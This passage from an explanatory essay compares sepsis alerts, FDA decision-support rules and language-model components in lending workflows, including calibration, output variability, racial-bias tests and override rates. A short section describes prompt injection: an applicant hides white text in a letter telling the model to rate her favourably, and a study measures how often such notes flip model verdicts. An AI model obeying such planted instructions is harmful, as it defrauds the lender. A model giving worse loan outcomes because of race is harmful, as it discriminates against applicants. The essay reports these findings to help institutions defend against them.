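| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version beat the first in every system. Its AUC matched or exceeded Epic's new claim of 0.83 to 0.86 everywhere except Michigan, where it fell just short. A score of 30 would raise an alarm in Michigan but not in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's cutoff could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that adjustment.

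The 60 percent figure also leaves out the sepsis cases in the last row of the table. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If the 30 percent excluded at Michigan count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all sepsis cases there.

Hospitals have been slow to act on such findings. Epic told the researchers that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

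### Why a good score may not help patients

The AUC depends on what counts as one prediction. A patient in hospital for a week receives hundreds of scores, and most tests judge the whole stay at once. That overstates how useful the model is to a nurse, who needs to know from a single score what is likely to happen soon. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint on the second version of Epic's model, reports an AUC of 0.86 for patients but only 0.62 for individual predictions. In the four-system study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

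A correct alert can also come too late to matter. At Emory, half of the correct warnings came no more than 1.4 hours before clinicians acted on their own initiative, and a quarter came no more than 36 minutes before. In the 2021 Michigan test, all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught had received timely antibiotics anyway. The hospital would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one patient whose treatment the model might have sped up, a much worse rate than one in eight.

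Staff must also be free to respond to alerts. Emory's six hospitals saw about 890 patients a day during the study. With the cutoff in the table, the model would flag roughly 75 of them, of whom about 19 would have sepsis. If a nurse needs 20 minutes to check each one, that takes 25 hours of nursing a day. This may be a good use of nurses' time, but they have to be available when the alerts appear, often just after admission, when staff are already busy. The hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, which doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate, or by raising the cutoff, which misses more patients. A bank makes the same choice when it sets the width of its referral band, but loan applications can wait until staff are free.

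*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which sorts patients into four risk levels and gives a multiplier for the odds of sepsis at each level, from 0.1 at the lowest to 8.3 at the highest. A doctor who had thought the chance of sepsis was 10 percent would revise it to about 1 percent at the lowest level or 48 percent at the highest. De Dombal used the same arithmetic, which lets doctors include what they already know about the patient. The AUC in outside patients was 0.81, no better than that of Epic's second version in the four systems, but a low result could at least support a decision to wait.

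None of these figures shows that fewer patients died. The four-system study was not designed to measure that. It also counted a patient as having an infection only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so its results left out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, much as a lender's results leave out refused applicants. An alert could also appear correct because it had prompted those orders. The researchers thought this effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced.

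### The American test for a medical device

Until a regulator intervenes, a hospital can switch on a sepsis score as easily as any other feature of its record software. In the United States the question is whether the software counts as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision support that meets four conditions. The agency's current reading of them is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law:

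- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works with medical information of the kind found in records, guidelines and published studies.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

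The digoxin warning can be exempt from regulation as a device because the doctor sees the potassium result and knows why it matters. But FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, and Epic's alerts fit this description. Such software counts as a device partly because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, however well the vendor has documented it. FDA also notes that people under time pressure are more inclined to follow a machine. A forecast of heart trouble in the years ahead can therefore be exempt, while a forecast for the next 24 hours from the same data is regulated.

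For less urgent software, FDA recommends that the vendor describe in plain language what data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it did in tests, and that the software flag missing patient data. One of FDA's examples is a model trained on 100,000 cases that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Despite its large training set, the model counts as a device because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used or which facts influenced the result.

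FDA relaxed one point in its January 2026 revision and now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the revision keeps much of the earlier policy and is not a fundamental deregulation. The fourth condition still depends on whether the software enables a doctor to check the basis of a recommendation. The product's legal status does not change if the doctor never does so, and the hospital has to find out for itself whether anyone is checking.

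### Language models in working clinics

A large language model can read the free text that a sepsis score or an Arden module does not use. One of the largest tests in routine care took place at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda and OpenAI reported in 2025 on AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes at fixed points in a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a possible concern and red for a serious one. Unlike de Dombal's program, AI Consult did not require clinicians to ask for advice. They kept the final decision.

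The study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records from a sample of the visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 25 would have one with it.

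This is better evidence than an examination score because it comes from busy clinicians treating real patients. But the reviewers saw only the records, and a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details can improve the notes as well as the care. The British forms had produced a similar gain without a computer. The groups did not differ significantly in whether patients reported feeling better. OpenAI also supplied the model and took part in the evaluation, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

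At first, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. They acted on more after Penda had colleagues coach them in using the tool and tracked how often they responded, so the results reflect both the model and that effort. A clinic that installs the same software without the coaching may get much less from it.

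## How a language-model component differs from a scorecard

AI Consult gave its warnings to a clinician, who could ignore them. In a lending workflow, the next step is often a rule that acts on the language model's output, so the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the bank uses the model for.

### Four jobs in a fixed workflow

A language model can extract fields for rules to use. Suppose the nurse uploads a letter from her hospital. The model finds her start date and salary and enters them in the fields that the rules engine and the scorecard read. An employee can easily check both entries against the letter.

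A language model can also choose from a fixed list, for example by sorting an applicant's explanation for four months out of work into one of five categories. Software can restrict the model to valid choices. The mortgage test in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) blocked every output except "A" for approve and "B" for deny. This guarantees an answer that the next step can read, but the answer may still be wrong.

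A bank can also have the model read the whole file and give it a score, say 71 out of 100, and approve everyone above 70. This looks like a scorecard, but the 71 isn't a sum of points assigned to each answer.

Finally, a model can route cases. It might send one file to the fraud team, another to an underwriter and a third straight to the scorecard. Sending a simple file to an underwriter only wastes her time, but if the model doesn't send her a difficult file, perhaps nobody will look at it again.

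### Reading what the form leaves out

The strongest argument for using a language model is that it can read the emails, letters and shop names that scorecards and the Authorizer's Assistant could not use.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models from six leading companies on 41 questions about an invented collection of credit memos, committee minutes and financial reports. Many questions required several linked look-ups. For example, to decide whether a fund may buy more of an asset, an analyst has to find the fund's current rules, the limit they set, and the fund's value in a separate report. The models answered 83 to 89 percent of the questions correctly when given only the relevant documents, and 68 to 81 percent when they had to search the whole collection.

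When given only the relevant documents, all six models answered every question that needed two look-ups correctly. On questions that needed five, they scored between 55 and 86 percent. Their true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over details such as the date format. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a bank can rely on a good model more for finding a date in a letter than for combining facts from five documents.

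Language models can work well with the older methods. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded useful features of each biopsy but combined them badly. A language model could similarly supply facts that application forms don't cover, and a scorecard could weigh them.

### No sample of past loans

A scorecard's weights come from loans with known outcomes. A vendor trains a language model on general text, and the bank then writes a prompt. Neither step connects the model's answers to whether the bank's borrowers repaid.

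This seems to make the model worse at ranking borrowers. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three small language models predicted loan repayment with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.67, while a model fitted to past loans reached 0.73. The GPT model in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), given a simple prompt, did no better than chance on Lending Club loans (AUC 0.505).

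Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, combined a language model with a fitted model to predict credit-card defaults. With a few example cases in its prompt, the language model had an AUC of 0.72, against 0.79 for the fitted model. Telling the language model to imitate a fitted model made no significant difference. Adding the fitted model's probability for each customer to the prompt raised the language model's AUC to 0.78. It then caught about 12 more of every 100 defaulters than the fitted model did, but a lender can also catch more defaulters by moving the fitted model's cutoff, so it would need a good reason to pay for the extra step.

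These comparisons favour the fitted models, since the cases were mostly tables of numbers with little for a language model to read. Newer language models may also rank borrowers better. But as with X-MATE's points, the bank couldn't use even a perfect ranking to work out how many good loans to expect for each bad one at a score of 71. It still needs a sample of past loans, so that it can run the model on the old applications and count the outcomes at each score.

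A lender can also train a model further on documents like its own. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a model trained this way on 8,400 short reports on financial statements, to help underwriters decide on small-business loans. But if the training examples contain underwriters' decisions instead of repayment outcomes, the model learns to copy the underwriters, including their mistakes.

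### Checking the model's stated confidence

Many workflows ask the model how confident it is and send the doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the nurse's bank accepts a category without review whenever the model states a confidence of 90 percent or more. Employees check 200 cases marked 90 percent by working out the right category themselves, and find that the model was right in 150, or 75 percent. The bank is getting one error in four when it expected one in ten. The margin of error with 200 cases is about 6 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

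The bank then repeats the check at other levels of confidence. (The numbers are invented.)

| Stated confidence | Cases checked | Right | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 200 | 172 | 86% |
| 99% | 200 | 188 | 94% |

If the bank wants at least 90 percent of the categories to be right at the cutoff, it must raise the cutoff from a stated 90 percent to 99 percent. If only 400 of each day's 1,000 cases reach 99 percent, people have to review the other 600.

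Resetting the cutoff helps only if answers with higher stated confidence are right more often. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the relevant documents in Sánchez's test, its stated confidence was at least 90 percent for all 123 answers and averaged 98.5 percent, while 83 percent of the answers were right. The confidence values were so close together that a cutoff could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. Among its answers with stated confidence of 90 percent or more, the average confidence was 94.5 percent and 94.8 percent were right.

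A model can also be badly overconfident and still give useful information. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis. It put its chance of success at 62 percent on average, and solved 10 percent of the problems. But it tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved. A bank could correct for this kind of overconfidence by moving the cutoff, as with a badly calibrated scorecard.

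The correction may not last if the cases change. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them now old. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A bank that checks its model on neatly typed explanations could therefore set the cutoff too low for blurred scans. The bank also cannot assume that every current model is usable in this way. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models on how well their stated confidence matched the correctness of their answers to four-option questions. Five did worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence.

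A decision model, a newer kind of software, returns a probability for each option without writing text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 decision models with general language models at judging which of two answers was better. The best-calibrated decision model's stated probabilities differed from observed rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 8.7 points for the four leading language-model judges.

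Good calibration can reduce the number of cases that need to go to a stronger model. Subramanian had a decision model judge every case and passed the ones it was least certain about to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with cutoffs chosen on separate cases. In a test of whether answers followed instructions, this matched the accuracy of Opus alone while sending it only 17 percent of the cases. In a test that required working out which answer was correct, accuracy was still about 2 points below Opus alone even when 60 percent of the cases went to it. A bank can't know in advance which test its own files will resemble.

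### Different answers to the same file

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can give one applicant different results if the bank submits the same file twice.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had several models score 572 CVs seven times each. They shortlisted the top five candidates for each job in each run, then compared those shortlists with one based on average scores. A typical run's shortlist omitted 18 percent of the candidates on the average-score shortlist with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 30 percent with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Some of this came from ties, because these models gave many candidates the same score. A decision model called Jev omitted only 3 percent, and another, Laya, gave identical results every time.

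Most of the cases whose outcome changes between runs are close to the cutoff. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times. Twenty-three students passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average mark was 19.9, with a pass mark of 20. A referral band around the cutoff would catch many such cases. The bank could also run each file three times and refer it if the answers differ, but this would miss any mistake the model makes all three times.

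Aggregate results can hide disagreement between runs of the same model. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research papers twice for relevance to a review. The first run found 261 of the 316 relevant papers and the second found 262, but the two runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 papers (8.3 percent).

A language model can give different results for the same application, which weakens the regression test that banks use for changes to their rules. When a bank compares results before and after it edits a prompt, some of the differences come from chance. If two runs of the same prompt disagree on 8.3 percent of applications, 10,000 applications would produce about 830 differences without any edit. The bank first has to run the old prompt twice to learn how many differences to expect.

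Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't always make the output repeatable, because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can alter how the graphics chip rounds its sums. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the chip does give exactly the same result every time it repeats the same multiplication. According to a forum summary of that work, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, and redesigning the calculations reduced this to one but made the model slower. A bank that runs its own model can make this change, but one that rents a model has to rely on the vendor.

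The vendor can also change the model itself, so it needs monitoring that a fixed scorecard didn't. There may not even be a record of which version answered. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of Jev and did not log which one it got in its main runs. A bank that did the same could not reproduce its decisions.

A bank that replaces a scorecard with a language model introduces variation it didn't have before. Loan officers are inconsistent too, though, and the model may well vary less than a department of them.

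### Language models as loan underwriters

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on lending decisions. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Since the versions were otherwise identical, any average difference between Black and white applicants had to come from the label.

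The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores. When the researchers replaced the race label with names that most Americans associate with Black or white people, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 percentage points in interest rates.

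With other models, approval rates for the same applications ranged from 58 percent for a version of GPT-3.5 to 100 percent for the smaller Llama 3, so switching models could have changed a lender's credit policy more than any ordinary cutoff adjustment. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74 percent of applications labelled Black, compared with nearly all of those labelled white. A scorecard always produces a score, so a workflow built around one may have no step for applications that don't get a usable answer.

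Adding an instruction to "use no bias" to both questions removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest gap by about 60 percent. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well. This is encouraging, but it also shows that a few words can strongly affect the results.

The researchers also tested whether the model could judge risk by giving it 1,000 loans with the real credit scores and no mention of race. In a later presentation, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that borrowers for whom it suggested higher rates fell behind more often. But its suggestions added little once the analysis included the credit score, so the model had mostly recovered information the lender already had.

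These models date from early 2024 or before, so their results are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current models. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues ran a similar test on four small open models in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026). They took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied and changed only the description of the neighbourhood, replacing a largely Black, Hispanic or Asian area with a mostly white one of similar income in the same city region. Three of the four models denied the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the original applications and 34.0 percent of the altered ones.

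They also added instructions against bias, with less success than Bowen's team. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 |

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in denials, but its reasons for denial differed in a way that a check of approval rates alone would have missed. Among Hispanic applications in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the altered ones.

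The test probably exaggerates what would happen at a careful lender. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority share but not the credit score, whereas a lender would include the score and could leave out the minority share. They also used a format that these models were not trained on, which may have weakened the added instructions. But leaving out a field is a less complete remedy for a language model than for a scorecard, because a model that reads the nurse's letter and bank statements may respond to her name, her address or the shops she uses.

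Gaps can also go in the opposite direction. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports its main result in its title, based on tests that included a $10,000 consumer loan. In Ul Haq and colleagues' CV test, neither GPT-6 model's scores changed significantly with race or gender, although run-to-run variation could have hidden a small effect. A bank therefore has to test the exact model and prompt it uses, running each case several times, rather than assume the direction of a bias from an earlier study.

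### Documents that contain instructions

An applicant can lie on a scorecard's form, but her answers can't change the scorecard's weights. A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, so it may follow an instruction that appears in the documents. For example, an applicant could add a line of tiny white text to a letter, telling the model to classify a gap in her employment as favourably as possible.

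Subramanian tested this by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two answers. The note reversed between 0.4 and 2.3 percent of previously correct verdicts for the four leading language-model judges, and between 0 and 49 percent for the 14 decision models. Two of the most accurate decision models were at opposite ends of that range, so a bank can't tell from a model's accuracy how often such a note would reverse its correct verdicts.

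A rate of 2 percent is low for honest mistakes but less reassuring against fraud, since a criminal can submit hundreds of applications with different wording. The most effective protection is probably to limit what the model decides. If it only chooses among five categories, and the best is worth 40 points more than the worst, a successful instruction can gain an applicant at most 40 points. If the model recommends whether to approve the loan, the same trick can gain the applicant the entire $12,000.

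### One model in several steps

A bank can easily reuse a language model it already has. The same model might extract the nurse's start date, classify her explanation, and then check the file for mistakes. If it misreads a start date of 2026 as 2016, the job rule won't apply, and the model may well repeat the misreading when it checks the file.

Adding a second company's model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were unrelated. In Sánchez's test, the six companies' models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between their results was 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4 questions. With a correlation of 0.21, both would be wrong on about 7, and with 0.43, on about 11. The second model would therefore catch about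 9 to 13 of the first model's 20 errors, while a bank that assumed independence would expect it to catch 16.

A check that doesn't use a language model is more likely to catch the rest. If the nurse's salary is paid into an account at the same bank, a simple rule can compare the start date from her letter with the date of her first salary payment.

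## What an override rate measures

Employees catch some errors that automatic checks miss. The usual measure of how often they step in is the override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from the system's decision or advice. Banks tend to blame a high rate on undisciplined staff, while hospitals tend to blame poor software. Either explanation may be wrong if nobody has checked what the rate counts and how the overrides turned out.

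### Choosing the denominator

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender. The scorecard passes 6,000 of them, and underwriters decline 300 of those anyway. It fails the other 4,000, and underwriters approve 200 of those. The 300 refusals are high-side overrides and the 200 approvals are low-side overrides.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gives its examiners a formula for each kind of override in *Retail Lending* (2021). It divides high-side overrides by the number of applicants at or above the cutoff, and low-side overrides by the number below it. Here both rates are 5 percent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, also uses an overall rate, which divides all overrides by all applicants, in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process*, a chapter of its 2007 credit card manual. That rate is also 5 percent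 here.

A lender could instead divide the 200 low-side approvals by all 5,900 approvals, which gives 3.4 percent. This is the share of new loans that went to applicants who failed the scorecard, while the 5 percent low-side rate is the share of failing applicants whom underwriters approved. Suppose an advertising campaign brings in another 4,000 applicants who fail, and underwriters approve 5 percent of them as before. The low-side rate stays at 5 percent, but low-side loans now make up 6.6 percent of approvals. The lender is taking more risk, even though its underwriters are no more lenient.

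When an underwriter at the nurse's bank approves someone who scored 655, which is in the referral band, the bank doesn't count an override, because the system made no decision. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), an OCC bulletin to national banks, called this way of counting inappropriate and recommended measuring from the top of the band. Suppose underwriters approve 1,200 of the 2,000 applicants in the band and 40 of the 2,000 who score below it. The low-side override rate is 2 percent (40 of 2,000) by the bank's count and 31 percent (1,240 of 4,000) by the OCC's. The OCC's method prevents a bank from lowering its rate just by widening the band, but the higher figure doesn't show a lack of discipline, since the bank created the band so that people would decide these cases.

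The reasons for overrides matter too. The OCC distinguishes policy overrides, which follow a special rule for certain applications; informational overrides, which use a fact the scorecard lacks; and intuitive overrides, which come from a "gut feeling". Meehl's broken leg would justify an informational override. If 210 of the 300 high-side refusals follow a bank rule about recent bankruptcies and 60 depend on new information, only the remaining 30, or 0.5 percent of the applicants who passed, come from an underwriter's feeling.

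### How lenders keep track of overrides

In *Model Management Best Practices*, FICO advises lenders to record a coded reason for every override, and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous", so that they can evaluate their underwriters' decisions. It also warns that regulators will ask who may approve an override. For example, a bank might let an underwriter approve applicants up to 10 points below the cutoff and require a manager's signature for anyone lower.

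The lender then has to see how these loans perform. FICO's rule of thumb is that low-side loans should do no worse than loans to people just above the cutoff. If 5 percent of the loans just above the cutoff go bad, the lender should expect no more than about 10 bad loans among its 200 low-side approvals. The count could easily be 4 or 16 by chance, but 20 would be good evidence that the underwriters' exceptions were costing money.

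This comparison depends on accurate records. The FDIC notes that lenders often keep the exception code on a loan even after the problem is gone. Suppose a bank approves borrowers with too much debt but instead removes the code when they pay some of it off. The loans that still have the code will be mostly those of borrowers who didn't, so the exceptions will seem riskier than they were.

High-side overrides are harder to assess because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. If there are many such overrides, FICO suggests approving a small portion to find out. Approving one in ten of the 300 would produce only 30 loans, so a lender of this size would need to keep doing this for a long time.

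Overrides also make the scorecard harder to test. Underwriters approve the most promising applicants who scored below the cutoff, and these may repay much better than their scores predict. An analyst who didn't know how the underwriters chose them could conclude that the cutoff was too high. The FDIC warns in *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of its manual, that overrides can seriously compromise a model's validation.

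### The 10 percent guideline

The OCC issued its 1997 bulletin after examiners found several kinds of misuse of scoring models, including excessive overrides. The agency was concerned that too many overrides would negate the use of a model. The FDIC later made the same point, writing that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

Discrimination was another concern, because an underwriter can make an exception for one applicant and not for another with the same score. Wayne Rushton, the OCC official who signed the bulletin, told American Banker that frequent overrides create a risk that banks will not apply their criteria uniformly. An average override rate can conceal differences between groups. Suppose 1,600 of the 4,000 applicants who failed are men and 2,400 are women, and underwriters approve 8 percent of the men and 3 percent of the women. The low-side rate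 is still 5 percent. OCC examiners therefore compare people with similar scores, checking whether the applicants who benefited from an override were better qualified than those the bank refused.

The bulletin told each bank to set its own maximum override rate, and accepted that overrides might rise for a while when a bank replaced human judgment with an automated system. Even so, a reader of Compliance Action, a newsletter for bank compliance staff, asked in 1999 whether examiners looked for discrimination once overrides passed 10 percent. The newsletter replied that this was the rumor, at least about the OCC, but that the written examination procedures contained no such rule. It recommended that banks start an internal audit at 5 percent or less.

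Neither the question nor the answer specified what the 10 percent was a percentage of. The nurse's bank would be far below the limit by its own count but far above it by the OCC's. The newsletter's advice on what to audit was more useful than the number. It recommended that banks look for patterns by branch and loan officer, and check whether loans the scorecard had rejected made up a disproportionate share of those in collection. If 20 officers each handle 200 of the applicants who failed, 19 officers could each approve 2 percent and one could approve 62 percent, and the bank's overall rate would still be 5 percent.

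### Medication alerts

Hospitals report much higher rates. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of these alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors used patients' charts and published guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Overall, they found between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, and the range was even wider for some types of alert.

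| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are approximate. For example, the review's summary gives 27 percent as the lowest figure for kidney alerts, but its list of studies includes one at 12 percent. The judges usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied their criteria consistently, though the criteria could still be wrong. One of the most common reasons clinicians gave was "will monitor", and someone would have to check later whether the monitoring took place.

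Hospitals also differ in what they count as an override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times, and clinicians overrode it 59.6 percent of the time. In most of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, and in a few they said they would order a different dose. In another 14.6 percent of alerts, they asked for a reminder at the next visit, which the study counted as a deferral. Counting deferrals as overrides would raise the rate to 74 percent, while counting only outright disagreement would make it far lower.

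### The same rate with different harm

In one intensive care unit in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 97.1 percent of kidney alerts and 96.8 percent of dose alerts. The judges considered 87.5 percent of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 43.9 percent of the dose overrides. That works out to about 121 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 kidney alerts and 543 per 1,000 dose alerts.

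Such a difference can seriously harm patients. In two imaginary hospitals, clinicians override 90 percent of alerts, and one in 20 inappropriate overrides injures someone.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 900 | 900 |
| Appropriate overrides | 860 | 540 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 40 | 360 |
| Patients injured | 2 | 18 |

Hospital A should remove or narrow most of its alerts, because 860 of them interrupted someone who was right to continue. Hospital B also has too many alerts, but it urgently needs to find out why clinicians dismiss the good ones. Real hospitals rarely have the data in the last row of this table. Only five of the 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them as a result of inappropriate overrides.

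A lower override rate can even accompany worse decisions. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, clinicians overrode 77.4 percent of allergy alerts and 60.2 percent of drug interaction alerts. But 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12 percent of the interaction overrides, so a hospital that started with the most frequently overridden alerts would have worked on the wrong type.

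### Why banks and hospitals interpret high rates differently

A scorecard weighs about ten facts, and the lender has usually tested it on thousands of loans. Many alerts check only one or two facts and ignore the rest of the case. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several poorly designed alerts. One meant for hospital admissions also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. Another, about suicide risk, could appear because of an old entry for depression on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for admission. Clinicians are right to dismiss such alerts.

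Even a well-designed alert may be wrong most of the time. Only 12 percent of the patients that Epic's first sepsis model flagged at Michigan had sepsis, so a clinician with perfect judgment would have dismissed 88 percent of those alerts.

Most applicants who fail a scorecard would have repaid. On the example scale from earlier, an applicant with a score of 580 has odds of 15 to 1, so about 15 of every 16 such applicants will repay. The lender still loses an average of $31 on each of these loans, because one default costs as much as 20 good loans earn. An underwriter who approves them sees mostly successes and may conclude that the scorecard is too strict. A bank therefore has good reason to distrust frequent low-side overrides, even when most of the borrowers repay.

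Override rates also depend on how much effort an override takes. A clinician can often dismiss an alert with a click, whereas an underwriter may need a written reason and a manager's signature. The two systems would therefore have different override rates even if their advice were equally good.

These are only starting assumptions, and a bank's scorecard can also be the problem. FICO advises lenders with rising overrides to check whether underwriters understand the score, and whether the model has deteriorated or lacks information the underwriters have.

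### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts may stop paying attention to all of them, including the important ones. Researchers often use the override rate as evidence of this "alert fatigue". *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, treats high override rates as the behavioural side of fatigue. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

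*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, also from 2026, argues that overrides don't necessarily indicate fatigue, since a clinician may override an alert that is a duplicate or doesn't fit the patient. This is the stronger position, because at Hospital A even clinicians with no fatigue would override at least 860 of the 1,000 alerts.

No agreed measure has replaced the override rate. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) covered 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, and the studies did not measure fatigue consistently. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues,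 2026) examined 22 earlier reviews. Only one defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and two reported how long clinicians took to respond.

Ray and colleagues propose looking for a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes such as a busier ward. Appropriate responses include both correct overrides and correct acceptances. If clinicians responded appropriately to 80 percent of alerts in the first three months and 60 percent a year later, the fall would suggest fatigue. A rate of 60 percent from the first day would suggest another problem, such as confusing alerts. The idea is sensible but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, untested. It could also miss clinicians who were already tired of alerts when measurement began, and it requires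 experts to keep reviewing charts.

### Very low rates

A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is examining it. The FDIC tells examiners to treat very few or no exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague for anything to count as an exception.

Suppose a bank uses an LLM to sort 1,000 applicants' explanations into categories and employees change 20 of them, an override rate of 2 percent. To find out whether the rate is low because the model was usually right or because employees missed its mistakes, the bank can have another employee classify 100 of the 980 unchanged cases without seeing the model's answers. If she finds 2 mistakes, the model's advice was good, but if she finds 15, the first group of employees missed roughly 147.

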